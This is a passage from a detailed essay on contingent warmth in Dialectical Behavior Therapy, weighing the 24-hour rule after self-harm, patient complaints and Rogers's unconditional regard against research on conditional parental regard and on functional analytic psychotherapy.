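- Somebody else covers for the therapist, so that nobody abandons the client, as Sonkiss (2012) explains in *Dialectical Behavior Therapy*.

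A client who has a strong urge to harm herself at nine in the evening can reach her therapist if she calls before acting on it. If she harms herself first, she cannot call until nine the next evening. In a clinic that offers emergency appointments only after self-harm, she would have the opposite incentive.

The rule cannot remove the relief that self-harm brings. Harned and colleagues acknowledge this and describe reduced contact as an aversive consequence for a behavior whose physical effects the therapist cannot change. If the rule works for a client who harms herself mainly for relief, it works as a punishment and as a reason to call sooner.

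Withholding calls after self-harm could also go wrong in at least two ways. A client who harms herself at nine may have another strong urge at three in the morning, when she cannot call the therapist, who knows her best. She might also hide the self-harm so that she can still call, and the therapist would then be coaching her without knowing the most important fact. The covering colleague offers some protection, though a very sympathetic one could supply the same reinforcer.

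Van Leeuwen and colleagues searched the literature up to March 2021 and found no controlled trials of what phone coaching adds to DBT or of the 24-hour rule. They think a trial would be delicate but feasible, because researchers have already tested telephone availability in schema therapy.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues recount the most relevant evidence, which comes from Linehan and Heard's reply to a critic of the first DBT trial. Clients in DBT and in ordinary treatment made about the same number of calls per month. In ordinary treatment, clients who called more also harmed themselves more often, but in DBT there was no such correlation. This would be expected if DBT had separated contact from self-harm. But the comparison covers the whole treatment, so it cannot show that the 24-hour rule was responsible. It also does not show whether the calls or the self-harm came first.

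Attention can also be separated from crises by giving it on a fixed schedule. Sonkiss observes that demanding hospital patients can escalate quickly if staff tell them to use the call button only in emergencies. He recommends a short visit with some validation every 30 to 60 minutes, whatever the patient has been doing. A DBT therapist can likewise schedule calls every Monday and Friday with a client who lets problems build up. This brings ΔP for crises close to zero without withdrawing attention, but it doesn't particularly encourage calm requests.

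### Observing limits

A therapist who takes a call at midnight and resents it will probably be colder at the next session, and the client won't know why. A therapist who observes her limits might say beforehand, "I can take calls until ten. After that I'm asleep, and I'd be no use to you." She presents the limit as her own because claiming that late calls were bad for the client would disguise her needs as treatment.

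Linehan wants therapists to hold their limits firmly but adapt them to the client, the time and the situation. A therapist with a new baby might stop taking calls at eight, and a therapist whose client is having a dangerous week might take them until midnight. Van Leeuwen and colleagues say that setting limits nobody has crossed is a common error. Linehan also teaches clients to ask in a way that makes the therapist want to talk to them. Chronically suicidal people depend on others' willingness to pick up the phone, so this skill helps them, even if teaching it can sound self-serving.

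Many therapists are nervous about taking calls from clients, but the figures are fairly reassuring. Oliveira and Rizvi's *Phone coaching in Dialectical Behavior Therapy* (2018), summarized in a review by van Leeuwen and colleagues, followed 51 adults with borderline personality disorder, who called their therapists an average of 2.55 times a month. Another study in the review found that more frequent contact went with greater satisfaction for both clients and therapists, and with fewer clients dropping out. Whether clients' calls went beyond their therapists' limits had no detectable relation to results.

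*The Effect of Therapist Availability on the Frequency of Patient-Initiated Between-Session Contact* found that therapists' policies generally had little connection with how often patients phoned, but that therapists who were more willing to take crisis calls received fewer of them. Patients may feel less need to call when they know they can, or therapists who get few crisis calls may find it easy to be willing.

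### Breaks from therapy and the reversed contingency

If a client keeps doing something that makes treatment impossible and nothing else has worked, the therapist may suspend therapy for a while. DBT therapists call this a vacation from therapy. The therapist tells the client what has to change before therapy can resume, helps find other care in the meantime, and makes it clear that the therapist hopes the client will return.

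A break from therapy is a last resort because it takes all treatment away from someone who may badly need it. Harned and colleagues mark a therapist down for imposing a break on impulse, without first specifying the behavior and giving the client a reasonable chance to change it. If the therapist warns, "If you threaten the receptionist again, we'll stop for two weeks," the client at least knows what to avoid. A therapist who suspends therapy after a furious session because she can't face another one is acting mainly for her own relief.

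DBT therapists also reverse a contingency that many clients know from earlier treatment. Services often give the most help to people in crisis, so when a client stops harming herself or spends less time in hospital, her therapist sees her less often, although she wanted to continue. From her point of view, she lost the therapist because she got better. In DBT, client and therapist agree to work together for a set period, and the therapist generally renews the agreement only if the harmful behavior has decreased and the client is using more skills.

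Suppose a client harms herself eight times in the first half of the year and twice in the second. In another treatment, her therapist might now discharge her. A DBT therapist can offer her another year, perhaps to work on finding a job and friends, so that she no longer has to be ill to continue therapy.

One objection to the rule is that a client who does not improve may lose the treatment. DBT therapists can answer that another year of a treatment that isn't working would not help her, and that she might do better elsewhere. This is a good answer if other treatment is available to her, but a much weaker one if the service has told her that only DBT works. The rule also gives her a reason to overstate her progress, and the therapist can only partly check what she reports against the daily record.

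### When the client trains the therapist

Clients' warmth also depends on what the therapist does. In Prada and colleagues' example, the client rewarded bad treatment by becoming friendly when the therapist dropped the subject of self-harm. Prada and colleagues add that slow progress leaves therapists open to criticism and discouragement. If a client goes silent for ten minutes after useful questions but chats pleasantly after useless ones, a tired therapist can end up asking mostly useless ones without deciding to.

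Marks's account of Jane shows how a therapist can instead get stuck pushing too hard. In session 14, Jane strongly wanted to quit. Marks argued that DBT could help her until she half-heartedly agreed and promised to practice mindfulness. Earlier arguments had ended the same way. He forgot to ask about the exercises she had promised two weeks earlier, which he counts as his own therapy-interfering behavior. Her agreement ended an unpleasant conversation, so it may well have reinforced his arguing, even though it changed little for her.

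The therapist's team told him that the plan was sound but that he kept starting sessions with acceptance and finishing them with pressure. At a later meeting, with six sessions left, he became upset and rejected one suggestion after another. His colleagues treated him much as he was supposed to treat his client, Jane. They were kind, and then pointed out that he was now as hopeless as she was. He calmed down and asked for help again.

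In session 22, Jane turned down every idea Marks had about how her boyfriend could help. Instead of offering another, Marks told her he was frustrated. She said she felt the same way about getting what she needed from people, and they discussed telling her boyfriend this. She later told her boyfriend how she felt in a joint session, and Marks reports substantial progress after that. This is one case, described by the therapist, and the joint session may have helped more than the change in his manner. But his pushing had clearly not worked, and he stopped only because other people got him to.

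### What patients object to

Some former clients say DBT harmed them, and they object partly to how therapists gave and withheld support. Lawson and Farquharson (2025), in *First do no harm*, interviewed eight clients and seven staff in Britain who had experienced or seen negative effects. One client, whom they call Sophie, had to wait 24 hours after self-harm before she could contact the team. She felt rejected and said her self-injury escalated. Another, Bea, said staff had treated her crying as therapy-interfering behavior and "blackmailed" her with rewards. Almost all the clients mentioned feeling manipulated, and almost all said DBT had silenced them.

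The authors recommend that therapists stop using withdrawal of warmth altogether. Their interviews are good evidence that some clients feel hurt by how DBT therapists use rewards and withdraw support, but not of how often this happens, because the authors looked for participants with bad experiences. The authors also could not determine whether these clients had received full DBT.

Other patients value the same arrangements. In a story published by Healthcare Improvement Scotland (2026), a patient called Lisa says that when she calls for coaching, the person who answers always knows her and what helps her. Gillespie, Murphy and colleagues interviewed twelve people at least two years after they finished DBT. The interviewees described lasting improvements in their lives, but the researchers had recruited people who said DBT had helped them, so these interviews can't show how common harm is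 either.

DBT therapists have a reasonable reply to the charge of manipulation. Koerner points out that everybody responds contingently all the time. When someone tells you something personal, your reaction makes them more or less likely to go on, whether you intend it or not. A therapist who ignores this will tend to respond in whatever way eases her own discomfort. Koerner adds that contingency management does feel manipulative unless clients already feel the therapist is on their side.

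This reply does not show that deliberate coolness is safe. A client can avoid a friend who turns cold, but she may have waited two years for this therapist and have nobody else to call. If she grew up with people who withdrew affection when she was upset, she may also be unable to tell the therapist's coldness from theirs.

The other common reply is that these clients received bad DBT, which is probably true of some of them. Harned and colleagues expect therapists to attend to the client's emotions throughout every session, which is hard to reconcile with treating crying as an offense. One staff member in Lawson and Farquharson's study had seen the same techniques work very well when some people used them and badly when others did. Another could not offer phone coaching because her employer would not give her a phone. If a service like that still enforces the 24-hour rule, clients have nobody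 to call before they self-harm and lose contact afterward.

But a therapist could also follow the procedure faithfully and mistake silence for improvement. Amanda, another of the clients, said that she no longer phones crisis lines or speaks up when she feels bad. A therapist who tracked only escalations might conclude that she had improved. The therapist would have to count calm requests as well. If escalations fall and calm requests rise, the client has found a better way to get help, but if both fall, the therapist may have taught her not to ask for it.

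## The regard that does not depend on behavior

Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who founded client-centered therapy, thought clients change when a therapist accepts them whatever they say or feel. In 1957 he proposed six conditions that he considered necessary and sufficient for a client's personality to change. *Summary and Evaluation of Carl Rogers’ Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (Eager, 2010) lists them. The therapist and client are in psychological contact, the client is anxious or vulnerable, and the therapist is genuine, feels unconditional positive regard for the client and understands the client's point of view. The client also notices the regard and the understanding, at least a little.

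Unconditional positive regard means caring for the client as a separate person who is free to have their own feelings. Rogers (1986), in *Client centered therapy*, later described it as nonjudgmental acceptance of whatever the client is at that moment. He treated it as a matter of degree and conceded that completely unconditional regard might exist only in theory.

If Rogers was right, contingent warmth looks like a mistake. He argued that people who grow up with conditional affection acquire "conditions of worth". *Parental conditional regard* (Haines and Schutte, 2022) explains this as the belief that one deserves love only if one meets certain conditions. A DBT client whose therapist is warmer when she asks calmly than when she makes threats may well learn to ask calmly. But she might also conclude, roughly as her family taught her, that people can only bear her when she is calm.

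*Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy* (Rogers, 1946) allows limits on clients' behavior but not on their attitudes. A client may have to leave at the end of the hour, but the counselor fully accepts the client's wish to stay. The therapist who ended Carla's sessions on time while sympathizing with her would meet this standard. It is harder to meet for a therapist who turns cool toward a client, because a cool tone usually expresses an attitude toward the client.

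The evidence for Rogers's full claim is inconclusive. Eager's review quotes one psychologist who concluded that each condition is linked to good outcomes, but that nobody has proved or disproved that the conditions are necessary or sufficient. Another thought that some clients need more technical help, such as homework or relaxation training, and that a warm, accepting stance can occasionally do harm. The objection to contingent warmth could still hold, because a client may need acceptance even if it is not enough to produce change.

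### Whether Rogers was unconditional

Charles Truax, a psychologist who had worked with Rogers, checked whether Rogers's warmth depended on what his client said. In *Reinforcement and Nonreinforcement in Rogerian Psychotherapy* (1966), Truax took 40 short excerpts from recordings of one long and successful therapy. Raters scored each excerpt for Rogers's empathy, warmth and directiveness, and for nine kinds of client behavior.

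Rogers responded selectively to five of the nine. He tended to be more empathic, warmer or less directive when the client showed insight, drew finer distinctions about her feelings, worked on her problems, spoke clearly, or talked in a style like his own. He did not respond selectively to anxiety, blocking, emotional release or negative feelings.

If Rogers's responses were reinforcers, the first five behaviors should have changed over the therapy and the other four should have stayed much the same. This prediction held for seven of the nine. The client showed more insight, finer distinctions, more work on problems and more of Rogers's style, but did not become clearer. Of the other four behaviors, only negative feelings changed, becoming more common.

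This result is weaker than it sounds. If each prediction were a coin toss, at least seven of the nine would be right about 9% of the time, and the nine behaviors overlap, since a client can hardly show insight without drawing distinctions. Truax also had no comparison case. A client who was improving for some other reason would probably show more insight anyway, and it is easier to be empathic towards someone who says clearly what she feels. Raters may also respond more to a counselor's general style than to how well each reply fits.

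Truax's analysis is therefore better evidence that Rogers's warmth varied than that the variation changed the client. The variation matters even if it had no effect on her, both for DBT and for the dispute about control that Rogers had been having with the behaviorist B. F. Skinner since the 1950s. If the best-known advocate of unconditional regard was warmer after some statements than others, other therapists are unlikely to be more consistent. But the ratings can't show that Rogers cared less about his client when she was confused, because his regard for her may have stayed constant while his tone varied.

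### Parents' conditional regard

Psychologists have studied the harm Rogers feared mostly in families. In *The Emotional Costs of Parents' Conditional Regard*, Assor, Roth and Deci (2004) asked 110 university students how much their parents' affection had depended on each of four things: hiding negative emotions, helping others, doing well at school, and doing well at sport. For example, students rated how often they had felt that their father's affection depended on their not crying. The students also reported how they behaved now and how they felt about it.

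Students who remembered more conditional affection from their parents did somewhat more of what their parents had wanted, except at school. They also felt more of an inner compulsion to do it. Depending on the parent and the area of life, remembered conditional affection had correlations of 0.15 to 0.53 with this compulsion, 0.13 to 0.38 with unstable self-esteem, and 0.13 to 0.51 with resentment of the parent.

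Assor and colleagues attribute the pattern to introjection, in which a child takes on a rule without coming to agree with it. A boy whose father is affectionate only when the boy plays well may keep playing for years because he feels worthless when he stops. The data fit this explanation reasonably well. Mothers' conditional regard for hiding emotions predicted that students would hide them (standardized coefficient 0.22), but the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for inner compulsion.

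In a second sample, 124 mothers described how their own parents had responded to their success at school. Mothers whose parents had been more conditional in their affection tended to have lower self-esteem, and their daughters tended to see them as more conditional too. The correlations were modest, between 0.19 and 0.36 in size.

Adding warmth for good behavior may do harm even if the therapist never withdraws any. *The Emotional and Academic Consequences of Parental Conditional Regard* (Roth, Assor and colleagues, 2009) compared parents' use of extra affection and withdrawn affection in a study of 325 Israeli ninth-graders. Withdrawn affection was associated with resentment, which was in turn associated with trouble managing emotions. Extra affection was associated with inner compulsion, and through it with suppressing emotions. Children whose parents took their point of view and left them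 room for choice handled emotions better than children whose parents used either practice.

Haines and Schutte pooled 31 samples and found the same division. Compulsion was more strongly linked to extra affection, and depression to withdrawn affection. Overall, conditional regard correlated at 0.33 with compulsive motivation, 0.29 with self-esteem that depends on success, 0.22 with depressive symptoms and −0.24 with relationship quality. These effects are small to moderate. A correlation of 0.22 means that conditional regard accounts for about 5% of the variation in depressive symptoms.

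It may cause even less than that, because nearly all of this research compares people's reports at one time or asks young adults to look back. Someone who is depressed or angry with her mother may remember her mother's love as more conditional than it was, and a child who is already struggling may get a less steady response from worn-out parents.

### How much of this applies to therapy

A DBT client differs from a child in ways that should help her. She has agreed to the goals, she can ask why the therapist went quiet, and she can leave, even if leaving is hard. The therapist also validates her feelings, much as the parents in Roth and colleagues' third group did. DBT therapists therefore combine two practices that this research treats as opposites, and the studies of parents don't show what effect the combination has.

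However, Assor and colleagues found some of the clearest harms in an area uncomfortably close to therapy, the control of emotion, which they measured as hiding anger, fear and sadness. A DBT therapist wants the client to express her fear, and responds most warmly when she says "I'm frightened about the hearing." But the client has to notice that the therapist is rewarding the way she expressed it. If she notices only that the therapist went flat when she shouted, she may learn to hide her fear, as Amanda seems to have done.

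The studies also leave out how much warmth a person gets for doing nothing in particular. Suppose one therapist responds warmly to 95% of calm requests and is warm 65% of the rest of the time, while another responds warmly to 35% of calm requests and is warm 5% of the rest of the time. The difference between the two rates, ΔP, is 0.3 for both therapists, so both give the client the same reason to ask calmly. But the second client gets much less warmth, and most of it depends on asking calmly.

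The questionnaire for the parent studies measures something like ΔP. Even a child with a very loving mother could truthfully agree with the item about getting more affection than usual for being helpful. So the results don't show whether a high baseline of affection protects children from the harms of conditional regard. It seems plausible that it does, because a child who already gets plenty of affection has less to lose.

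One result from DBT is mildly reassuring. Prada and colleagues describe a trial in which DBT clients became more self-affirming and self-loving, and attacked themselves less, during treatment and the year after it. If contingent warmth had affected them the way conditional love is supposed to, their self-regard should have become less secure. But those clients also had skills training, a group and a year of validation, any of which could have outweighed some harm from contingent warmth.

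### What may vary and what may not

Koerner answers Rogers's objection by calling a good base of noncontingent regard a prerequisite for contingency management, which she says otherwise feels manipulative or coercive. *Therapeutic alliance and dropout in patients with borderline pathology* describes the relationship in DBT as both a tool for making treatment work and therapeutic in itself. A therapist who treated the relationship only as a tool could make all of it conditional on the client's behavior.

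In practice, the therapist has to keep apart three things that people often call warmth:

| What the therapist gives | Whether it depends on behavior | What she does when the client shouts at her |
|---|---|---|
| Regard for the person: honesty, courtesy, and work towards the client's goals | No | She still wants things to go well for the client, and says so |
| Help in danger | Only on how great the danger is | She assesses the risk or makes sure that somebody else does |
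| Warmth of tone: smiles, jokes, enthusiasm, extra time | Yes, within limits | She speaks more flatly until the client says what she needs |

The 24-hour rule fits awkwardly in the second row because the client's behavior affects who helps her. DBT therapists can defend the rule as long as someone competent answers when she is in danger. If no one does, that help has become conditional on her behavior, and the rest of the practice is no longer defensible.

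A therapist should limit how cold her tone gets, because a sufficiently cold tone is itself a lack of regard. She can go from enthusiastic to neutral when a client insults her, but if she turns sarcastic or contemptuously silent, she can't claim she still respects the client. She should also drop the coolness as soon as the client does something better, because staying distant twenty minutes after an apology is holding a grudge.

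Regard in this sense is partly a commitment, which makes it easier to keep constant than a feeling. One critic in Eager's review says that nobody can be both consistently and genuinely unconditional, since therapists' own troubles limit how much they can accept. An annoyed therapist can't be genuine while hiding her annoyance or unconditional while showing it. But a DBT therapist can sound somewhat annoyed and still prepare properly for the next session. If she stops wanting the client to get better, she should take the problem to her team and probably not use her tone as a reinforcer until they have solved it.

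Rogers could reply that many parents would also say they love their child whatever happens and are only disappointed by the school report. Haines and Schutte note that parents may think their regard is unconditional while the child experiences it as conditional, and researchers in this field go by the child's experience. By that standard, the therapist's three-part distinction helps only if the client can see it.

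### Whether the client can tell the difference

Clients can't observe a therapist's regard directly. Eelen, Depreeuw and Van Den Bergh (2018) make this objection to Rogers in *The Therapist as Conditioned Stimulus*. His sixth condition requires the client to perceive the therapist's attitude, but the client perceives only concrete behavior, such as words, eye contact and tone of voice. So when a therapist varies her tone, she varies some of the main evidence the client has about her regard.

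A made-up calculation shows what the client is up against. Suppose she is 50% sure that her therapist cares about her. She shouts, and the therapist goes flat. A therapist who had given up on her would go flat 90% of the time, she thinks, and a caring one only 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, her confidence falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.18.

If the therapist has explained beforehand that she goes quiet when people shout and that this doesn't change how much she cares, the client might raise the 20% to 80%. If the therapist has also looked after the client well for months, the client might start out 90% sure.

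| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Client starts 50% sure that the therapist cares | 18% | 47% |
| Client starts 90% sure | 67% | 89% |

With both a good record and an explanation, the client loses almost no confidence. This is one possible explanation for Koerner's order. A therapist who starts varying her tone in the second week, before the client has much reason to trust her, is in the situation shown in the top row.

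Some of the therapist's warmth has to come when the client has done nothing to earn it. If she is kind only after good behavior, the client learns that she approves of the behavior but learns little about how she sees them. She can be warm at the start and end of every session, remember the date of a client's housing hearing, and ask how it went. Because the greeting comes at a fixed time, it is unlikely to reinforce any particular behavior.

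People don't do this calculation when they are upset. A client who is 90% sure of her therapist's regard on Monday may be certain on Friday night that everyone hates her, and the explanation she understood earlier won't help her then. When the therapist goes quiet, she may have to repeat the explanation: "I'm not going anywhere. I can't think while you're shouting."

Many clients seem to perceive acceptance in DBT. *Transdiagnostic patient experiences of dialectical behavioural therapy* (Hall, Gregg and colleagues, 2025) brought together 32 studies of 414 people who had taken part in programs with a DBT skills group. These people valued safety and validation, among other things, which makes it hard to believe that DBT generally feels like conditional love. But the review is mainly about groups, and it can't show how clients felt when an individual therapist became less warm.

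Koerner's claim that the base must come first has little direct evidence either. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* used language models to rate 1,573 therapy sessions. Clients disclosed slightly more just after an empathic response, but good rapport in the previous session had no reliable association with what clients did next. The design could not show whether rapport changes how clients respond to a therapist's behavior, which a test of Koerner's claim would have to show.

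Therapists can find out how their own clients perceive their regard. The Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire based on Rogers's conditions, measures how much regard a client perceives separately from how conditional it seems. A client who feels respected but thinks the therapist's interest depends partly on what she talks about is more or less right. A therapist can also ask, "When I went quiet earlier, what did you think I felt about you?" Some clients will describe disapproval of their behavior ("That I was being rude"), and others a loss of regard for them ("That you'd finally had enough of me").

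Coolness is dangerous with a client who takes it to mean that the therapist may no longer care about her. She may shout louder to find out. A therapist who expects an extinction burst takes the shouting as a sign that the plan is working and stays cool, which frightens the client more. Fear and an extinction burst can look identical from outside. The therapist can get a clue by telling the client plainly that she still wants to work with her. If that settles the client within a minute or two, she was probably afraid of losing the therapist. But the reassurance may also reinforce the shouting, so the therapist should give it before anyone has raised their voice.

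The client may instead become very well behaved. She makes more calm requests and stops making threats, and the therapist's records look excellent, but she is asking calmly because she is terrified of being dropped. Assor (2018), in *Parental Conditional Regard*, describes an older theory of why behaving well for this kind of reason brings so little relief. The child keeps performing because each success wins some affection, but never the unconditional regard the child wanted. A therapist might notice that such a client never disagrees with her, or that the client apologizes for making requests.

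If a client can't tell coolness from rejection, the therapist should stop using coolness and rely on responding well to calm requests. Lawson and Farquharson's advice to give up withdrawing warmth seems right for this client, even if it is too strict as a rule for every client. Progress will probably be slower, since threats may still bring some sympathy. The therapist can try a more neutral tone again once the client can say, "You're annoyed with me," without thinking that the relationship is over.

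## Evidence that a therapist's warmth changes behavior

A DBT therapist who saves her warmest response for calm requests assumes her warmth is a reinforcer. Psychologists first tested this kind of assumption with something much smaller than warmth.

### Verbal conditioning

In *The reinforcing effect of two spoken sounds*, Greenspoon (1955) asked people to say whatever words came to mind for fifty minutes. After every plural noun, he murmured "mmm-hmm" to one group, "huh-uh" to another, and neither to a third. According to EBSCO's *Verbal Conditioning*, the "mmm-hmm" group produced more than twice as many plurals, while "huh-uh" made plurals rarer. So "mmm-hmm" acted as a reinforcer and "huh-uh" as a punishment, although neither sound has any value in itself.

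Greenspoon interviewed the participants afterwards and excluded anyone who had noticed the connection between the murmur and the plurals. The rest had apparently changed what they said without knowing it, but other psychologists soon doubted this. In a common later version of the task, people made up sentences beginning with one of several pronouns, and the experimenter approved of certain pronouns. *Awareness in Verbal Conditioning* describes an experiment of this type that replaced the interview with a new, more objective test of awareness. Only the people who had noticed the connection between certain words and approval used those words more often.

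Hineline, in *La evolución de los desacuerdos conductistas/mentalistas*, recounts how the dispute over awareness came to divide two schools of psychology. Behaviorists saw no necessary role for awareness in conditioning, and cognitive psychologists objected loudly. The results alone could not settle the dispute, because awareness might be an effect of the conditioning. Someone who starts saying more plurals hears more murmurs, and so has more chances to work out that the plurals prompt them.

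Newer experiments have not settled whether people can learn from rewards without awareness. Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, found that people could learn to win money from cues they did not consciously see, provided they were attending to the right location. *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning* found no learning without conscious perception. Both experiments also differ from therapy, where a client consciously sees her therapist's smile but may not notice which of her behaviors it tends to follow.

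Reinforcement clearly works better when people notice that it depends on their behavior, and noticing may be necessary. This is little problem for a DBT therapist who explains what she is doing, since her client is supposed to notice. But it's uncertain how well anyone can shape people's behavior without telling them.

Another limit of the plural-noun experiments is that saying "chairs" instead of "chair" is easy, and people haven't learned to avoid plurals. A client who has learned that quiet requests get ignored has to make one anyway, which is frightening, before the therapist can respond to it.

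### Functional analytic psychotherapy

The best evidence about harder behavior comes from functional analytic psychotherapy (FAP), which the American psychologists Robert Kohlenberg and Mavis Tsai described in 1991. Its proposed mechanism is that the therapist naturally reinforces improvements during the session. FAP therapists mostly treat people who are depressed or have trouble with close relationships.

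FAP therapists look for two kinds of clinically relevant behavior (CRB). A CRB1 is an instance of the client's everyday problem that occurs in the session, and a CRB2 is an improvement on it. Nina showed a CRB2 when she quietly told her therapist that looking at the clock had hurt. Sulking for the rest of the hour, as she might with a friend, would have been a CRB1.

The therapist follows five rules:

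1. Watch for both kinds of behavior.
2. Evoke them, for example by asking how the client feels about the therapist.
3. Reinforce the improvements, as naturally as possible.
4. Notice what effect these responses have on the client.
5. Help the client see what sets off and maintains the behavior, and try the improvement elsewhere.

The third rule is the one relevant to contingent warmth. DBT therapists follow much the same rule, and in *The impact of the active components of functional analytic psychotherapy*, Landes, Kanter and colleagues (2013) suggest that it may be one of DBT's active ingredients. FAP researchers have also recorded what the therapist did immediately after each relevant client behavior, which is unusual in research on talking therapies.

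### Melissa and Dan

*The Effect of Contingent Reinforcement on Target Variables in Outpatient Psychotherapy* (Kanter, Landes and colleagues, 2006) reports on two depressed clients who began with ordinary cognitive behavioral therapy and later had functional analytic psychotherapy (FAP) added. Each client kept a daily record of two problems. If the problems stayed level in the first phase and changed when FAP began, FAP was a likely cause.

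Melissa, who was 24, constantly sought attention and approval and hid how she felt. She flirted with many men and found it hard to be faithful to her boyfriend. Both problems became much rarer soon after FAP began.

Dan, who was 42, had separated from his wife after a miscarriage and his own infidelity. One of his target behaviors was communicating badly with her. During FAP this fell to one day a week, but Dan explained that he was now avoiding all communication with her. His therapist pointed out that he seemed just as guarded in therapy. He came irregularly, filled in few records, and then dropped out. Kanter and colleagues suspect that he found the comparison unpleasant and began avoiding the therapist too.

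A third client improved during the first phase and so never received FAP. This was sensible treatment, but it means the other two cases provide no evidence about people who would have improved without FAP.

*A Micro-Process Analysis of Functional Analytic Psychotherapy's Mechanism of Change* (Busch, Kanter and colleagues, 2009) then examined recordings of all 20 of Melissa's sessions. After about 100 hours of training, coders worked in pairs to classify everything she and her therapist said. Sharing something painful counted as an improvement, and flirting or dodging a difficult subject as a problem. When two pairs coded the same material, they agreed well (kappa between 0.66 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

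| | Six sessions before FAP | Nine sessions with FAP |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements | 1 | 52 |
| Improvements that the therapist reinforced within three turns | 1 | 35 (67%) |
| Problems | 22 | 73 |
| Problems that the therapist discouraged within three turns | 5 (23%) | 50 (68%) |

Improvements rose from almost none of what Melissa said to about 5%. By the end of treatment, she no longer met the criteria for depression.

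These counts allow a rough estimate of contingency. During FAP, the therapist reinforced 67% of Melissa's improvements and at most four of her 73 problems, or about 5%. Comparing only improvements and problems, ΔP is about 0.67 − 0.05 = 0.62. The coders could record a reinforcing response only after one of these behaviors, so the estimate leaves out the great majority of the conversation, when the therapist may have been nearly as warm.

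The coders also judged whether a response was reinforcing partly by how Melissa seemed to react to it, so the 67% already includes some of the effect it is supposed to explain. They did not know when FAP began, but they knew the theory and could probably have guessed the session, because the therapist suddenly spent a third of his turns talking about the relationship.

Melissa's problem behavior is harder to interpret. It made up 4% of her turns before FAP, 15% in the first FAP session, and 2% by the last. Busch and colleagues expected the initial increase because the therapist had started provoking these behaviors on purpose. Their explanation is reasonable, but the increase is not much of a test because they would also have welcomed an immediate drop.

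Kanter, Manbeck and colleagues (2017), in *A comprehensive review of research on Functional Analytic Psychotherapy*, found similar rates in five other studies that coded sessions this way. Therapists followed 49% to 72% of improvements with an attempt at reinforcement. The lowest figure was for a man in couples therapy who did not improve. A single case can't establish that the lower rate caused his lack of improvement, especially since a client who rarely does anything new gives the therapist little to respond to.

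### Separating reinforcement from a good relationship

Melissa's therapist changed several things at once when he started FAP. He talked about their relationship, drew out difficult behavior and responded to it. Any of these might have helped her, and so might the passage of time.

Landes and colleagues controlled for the therapeutic relationship by making it good from the start. In the first phase, therapists were warm, genuine and enthusiastic about each client's progress outside therapy. They noticed relevant behavior in the session but did not deliberately evoke or reinforce it. With a woman who rarely started conversations, for instance, the therapist validated her feelings about her chronic pain but took care not to reward her for bringing up a topic. In the second phase, therapists added the remaining rules of functional analytic psychotherapy (FAP).

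The therapists mostly kept to the plan. In the last session of the first phase, between none and four of their roughly 100 turns broke it. In the first FAP session, between 36 and 75 turns used the added rules. The clients counted their own target behavior outside therapy:

| Client and target | Weekly average before | Weekly average with FAP | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: starting conversations | 0.25 | 2.13 | 0.056 |
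| 2: making critical comments (to be reduced) | 8.0 | 1.0 | 0.004 |
| 3: noticing his feelings and looking after himself | 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.049 |
| 4: being assertive when it felt risky | 1.40 | 3.75 | 0.101 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the change of phase had no effect. All four clients moved in the right direction, but only two of the differences meet the usual 0.05 standard. One of those two is for client 3, whose weekly figures never rose above his best week before FAP and who then stopped coming to therapy.

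Client 4 eventually asked to stop keeping records because he was now being assertive "all the time". Asking was itself the behavior the therapist wanted to encourage, so the therapist agreed, and the researchers lost the rest of their data. The client had been less assertive during two weeks when the therapist was away. This could have happened because the therapist was the main source of reinforcement and other people were not yet providing enough of it, or because the client needed reminding.

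The therapists were already warm in the first phase, so general warmth is a poor explanation for what changed. But FAP also added homework, and the therapists may have urged clients more directly to behave differently. In three of the four cases, the therapists spoke far more after FAP began, up to twice as much. Landes and colleagues acknowledge that homework alone could account for the results.

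In their review, Kanter and colleagues describe a Colombian study by Lizarazo and colleagues (2015). In the first phase, the therapist worked on each client's target behavior and deliberately evoked it, but did not reinforce improvements. For example, one client, a 25-year-old man with borderline personality disorder, tended to avoid and escape criticism, so the therapist could bring up something critical and see what he did. The therapist began reinforcing improvements only in the second phase.

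The three clients' behavior stayed the same or got worse while the therapist was only evoking it. After the therapist began reinforcing improvements, two clients' behavior improved steadily. The third kept patchy records, but all her available results were better than before. Improvements during sessions also became more frequent, rising from 17% to 52% of the young man's turns and from about 15% to 35% for the two women. All three had maintained their gains six months later.

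This is the most informative result of the series, because practice alone apparently did nothing. A client can rehearse taking criticism for weeks without improving if nothing good follows. But the second phase used full FAP, which also includes the fifth rule, where the therapist explains the behavior and encourages the client to try the improvement elsewhere.

Villas-Bôas and colleagues (2016) tested that rule separately with two clients in Brazil. They added it, took it away and added it again, without visible effect on the target behavior. Both clients had already improved after the therapist introduced the other four rules.

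Across these four studies, Kanter and colleagues count nine successes among eleven clients and conclude that reinforcement is the active part. Neither a good relationship, nor evoking the target behavior, nor adding explanations changed it, and reinforcement was present whenever it changed. The argument is reasonable, but it combines different clients, therapists and target behaviors, so an ingredient that had no effect on two people in Brazil might have mattered for Melissa.

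Reinforcement also nearly always came second, so the additional therapy clients had received by then could explain their improvement. Researchers could rule this out by withdrawing reinforcement again. Oshiro and colleagues (2012) came close by switching two clients back and forth between FAP and another behavioral therapy. Improvements made up 55% and 56% of the clients' turns in FAP sessions, compared with 36% and 44% in the other sessions. However, the raters knew the cases, and they measured behavior in the session, where a client may just do what that therapist seems to like that week.

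### Who drops out

Two of the six clients who switched from another treatment to FAP in the 2006 and 2013 studies, Dan and client 3, dropped out soon afterward. Both told their therapists that closer relationships had nothing to do with their problems, and both therapists kept arguing that they did.

Landes and colleagues suspect that the therapists in these sessions responded too much to problems and too little to improvements. If a client does almost nothing new, the therapist has little to reinforce, and the client mostly hears some form of "you're doing it again". A therapist can therefore follow the rules of contingent warmth and still end up criticizing the client. For a client who doesn't find closeness rewarding, "I feel closer to you when you tell me that" may be a punishment.

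Six clients are too few to estimate how often this happens. But the pattern fits DBT's requirement that therapist and client first agree on goals, since neither man had accepted the goal his therapist was reinforcing.

### Reward, information and expectation

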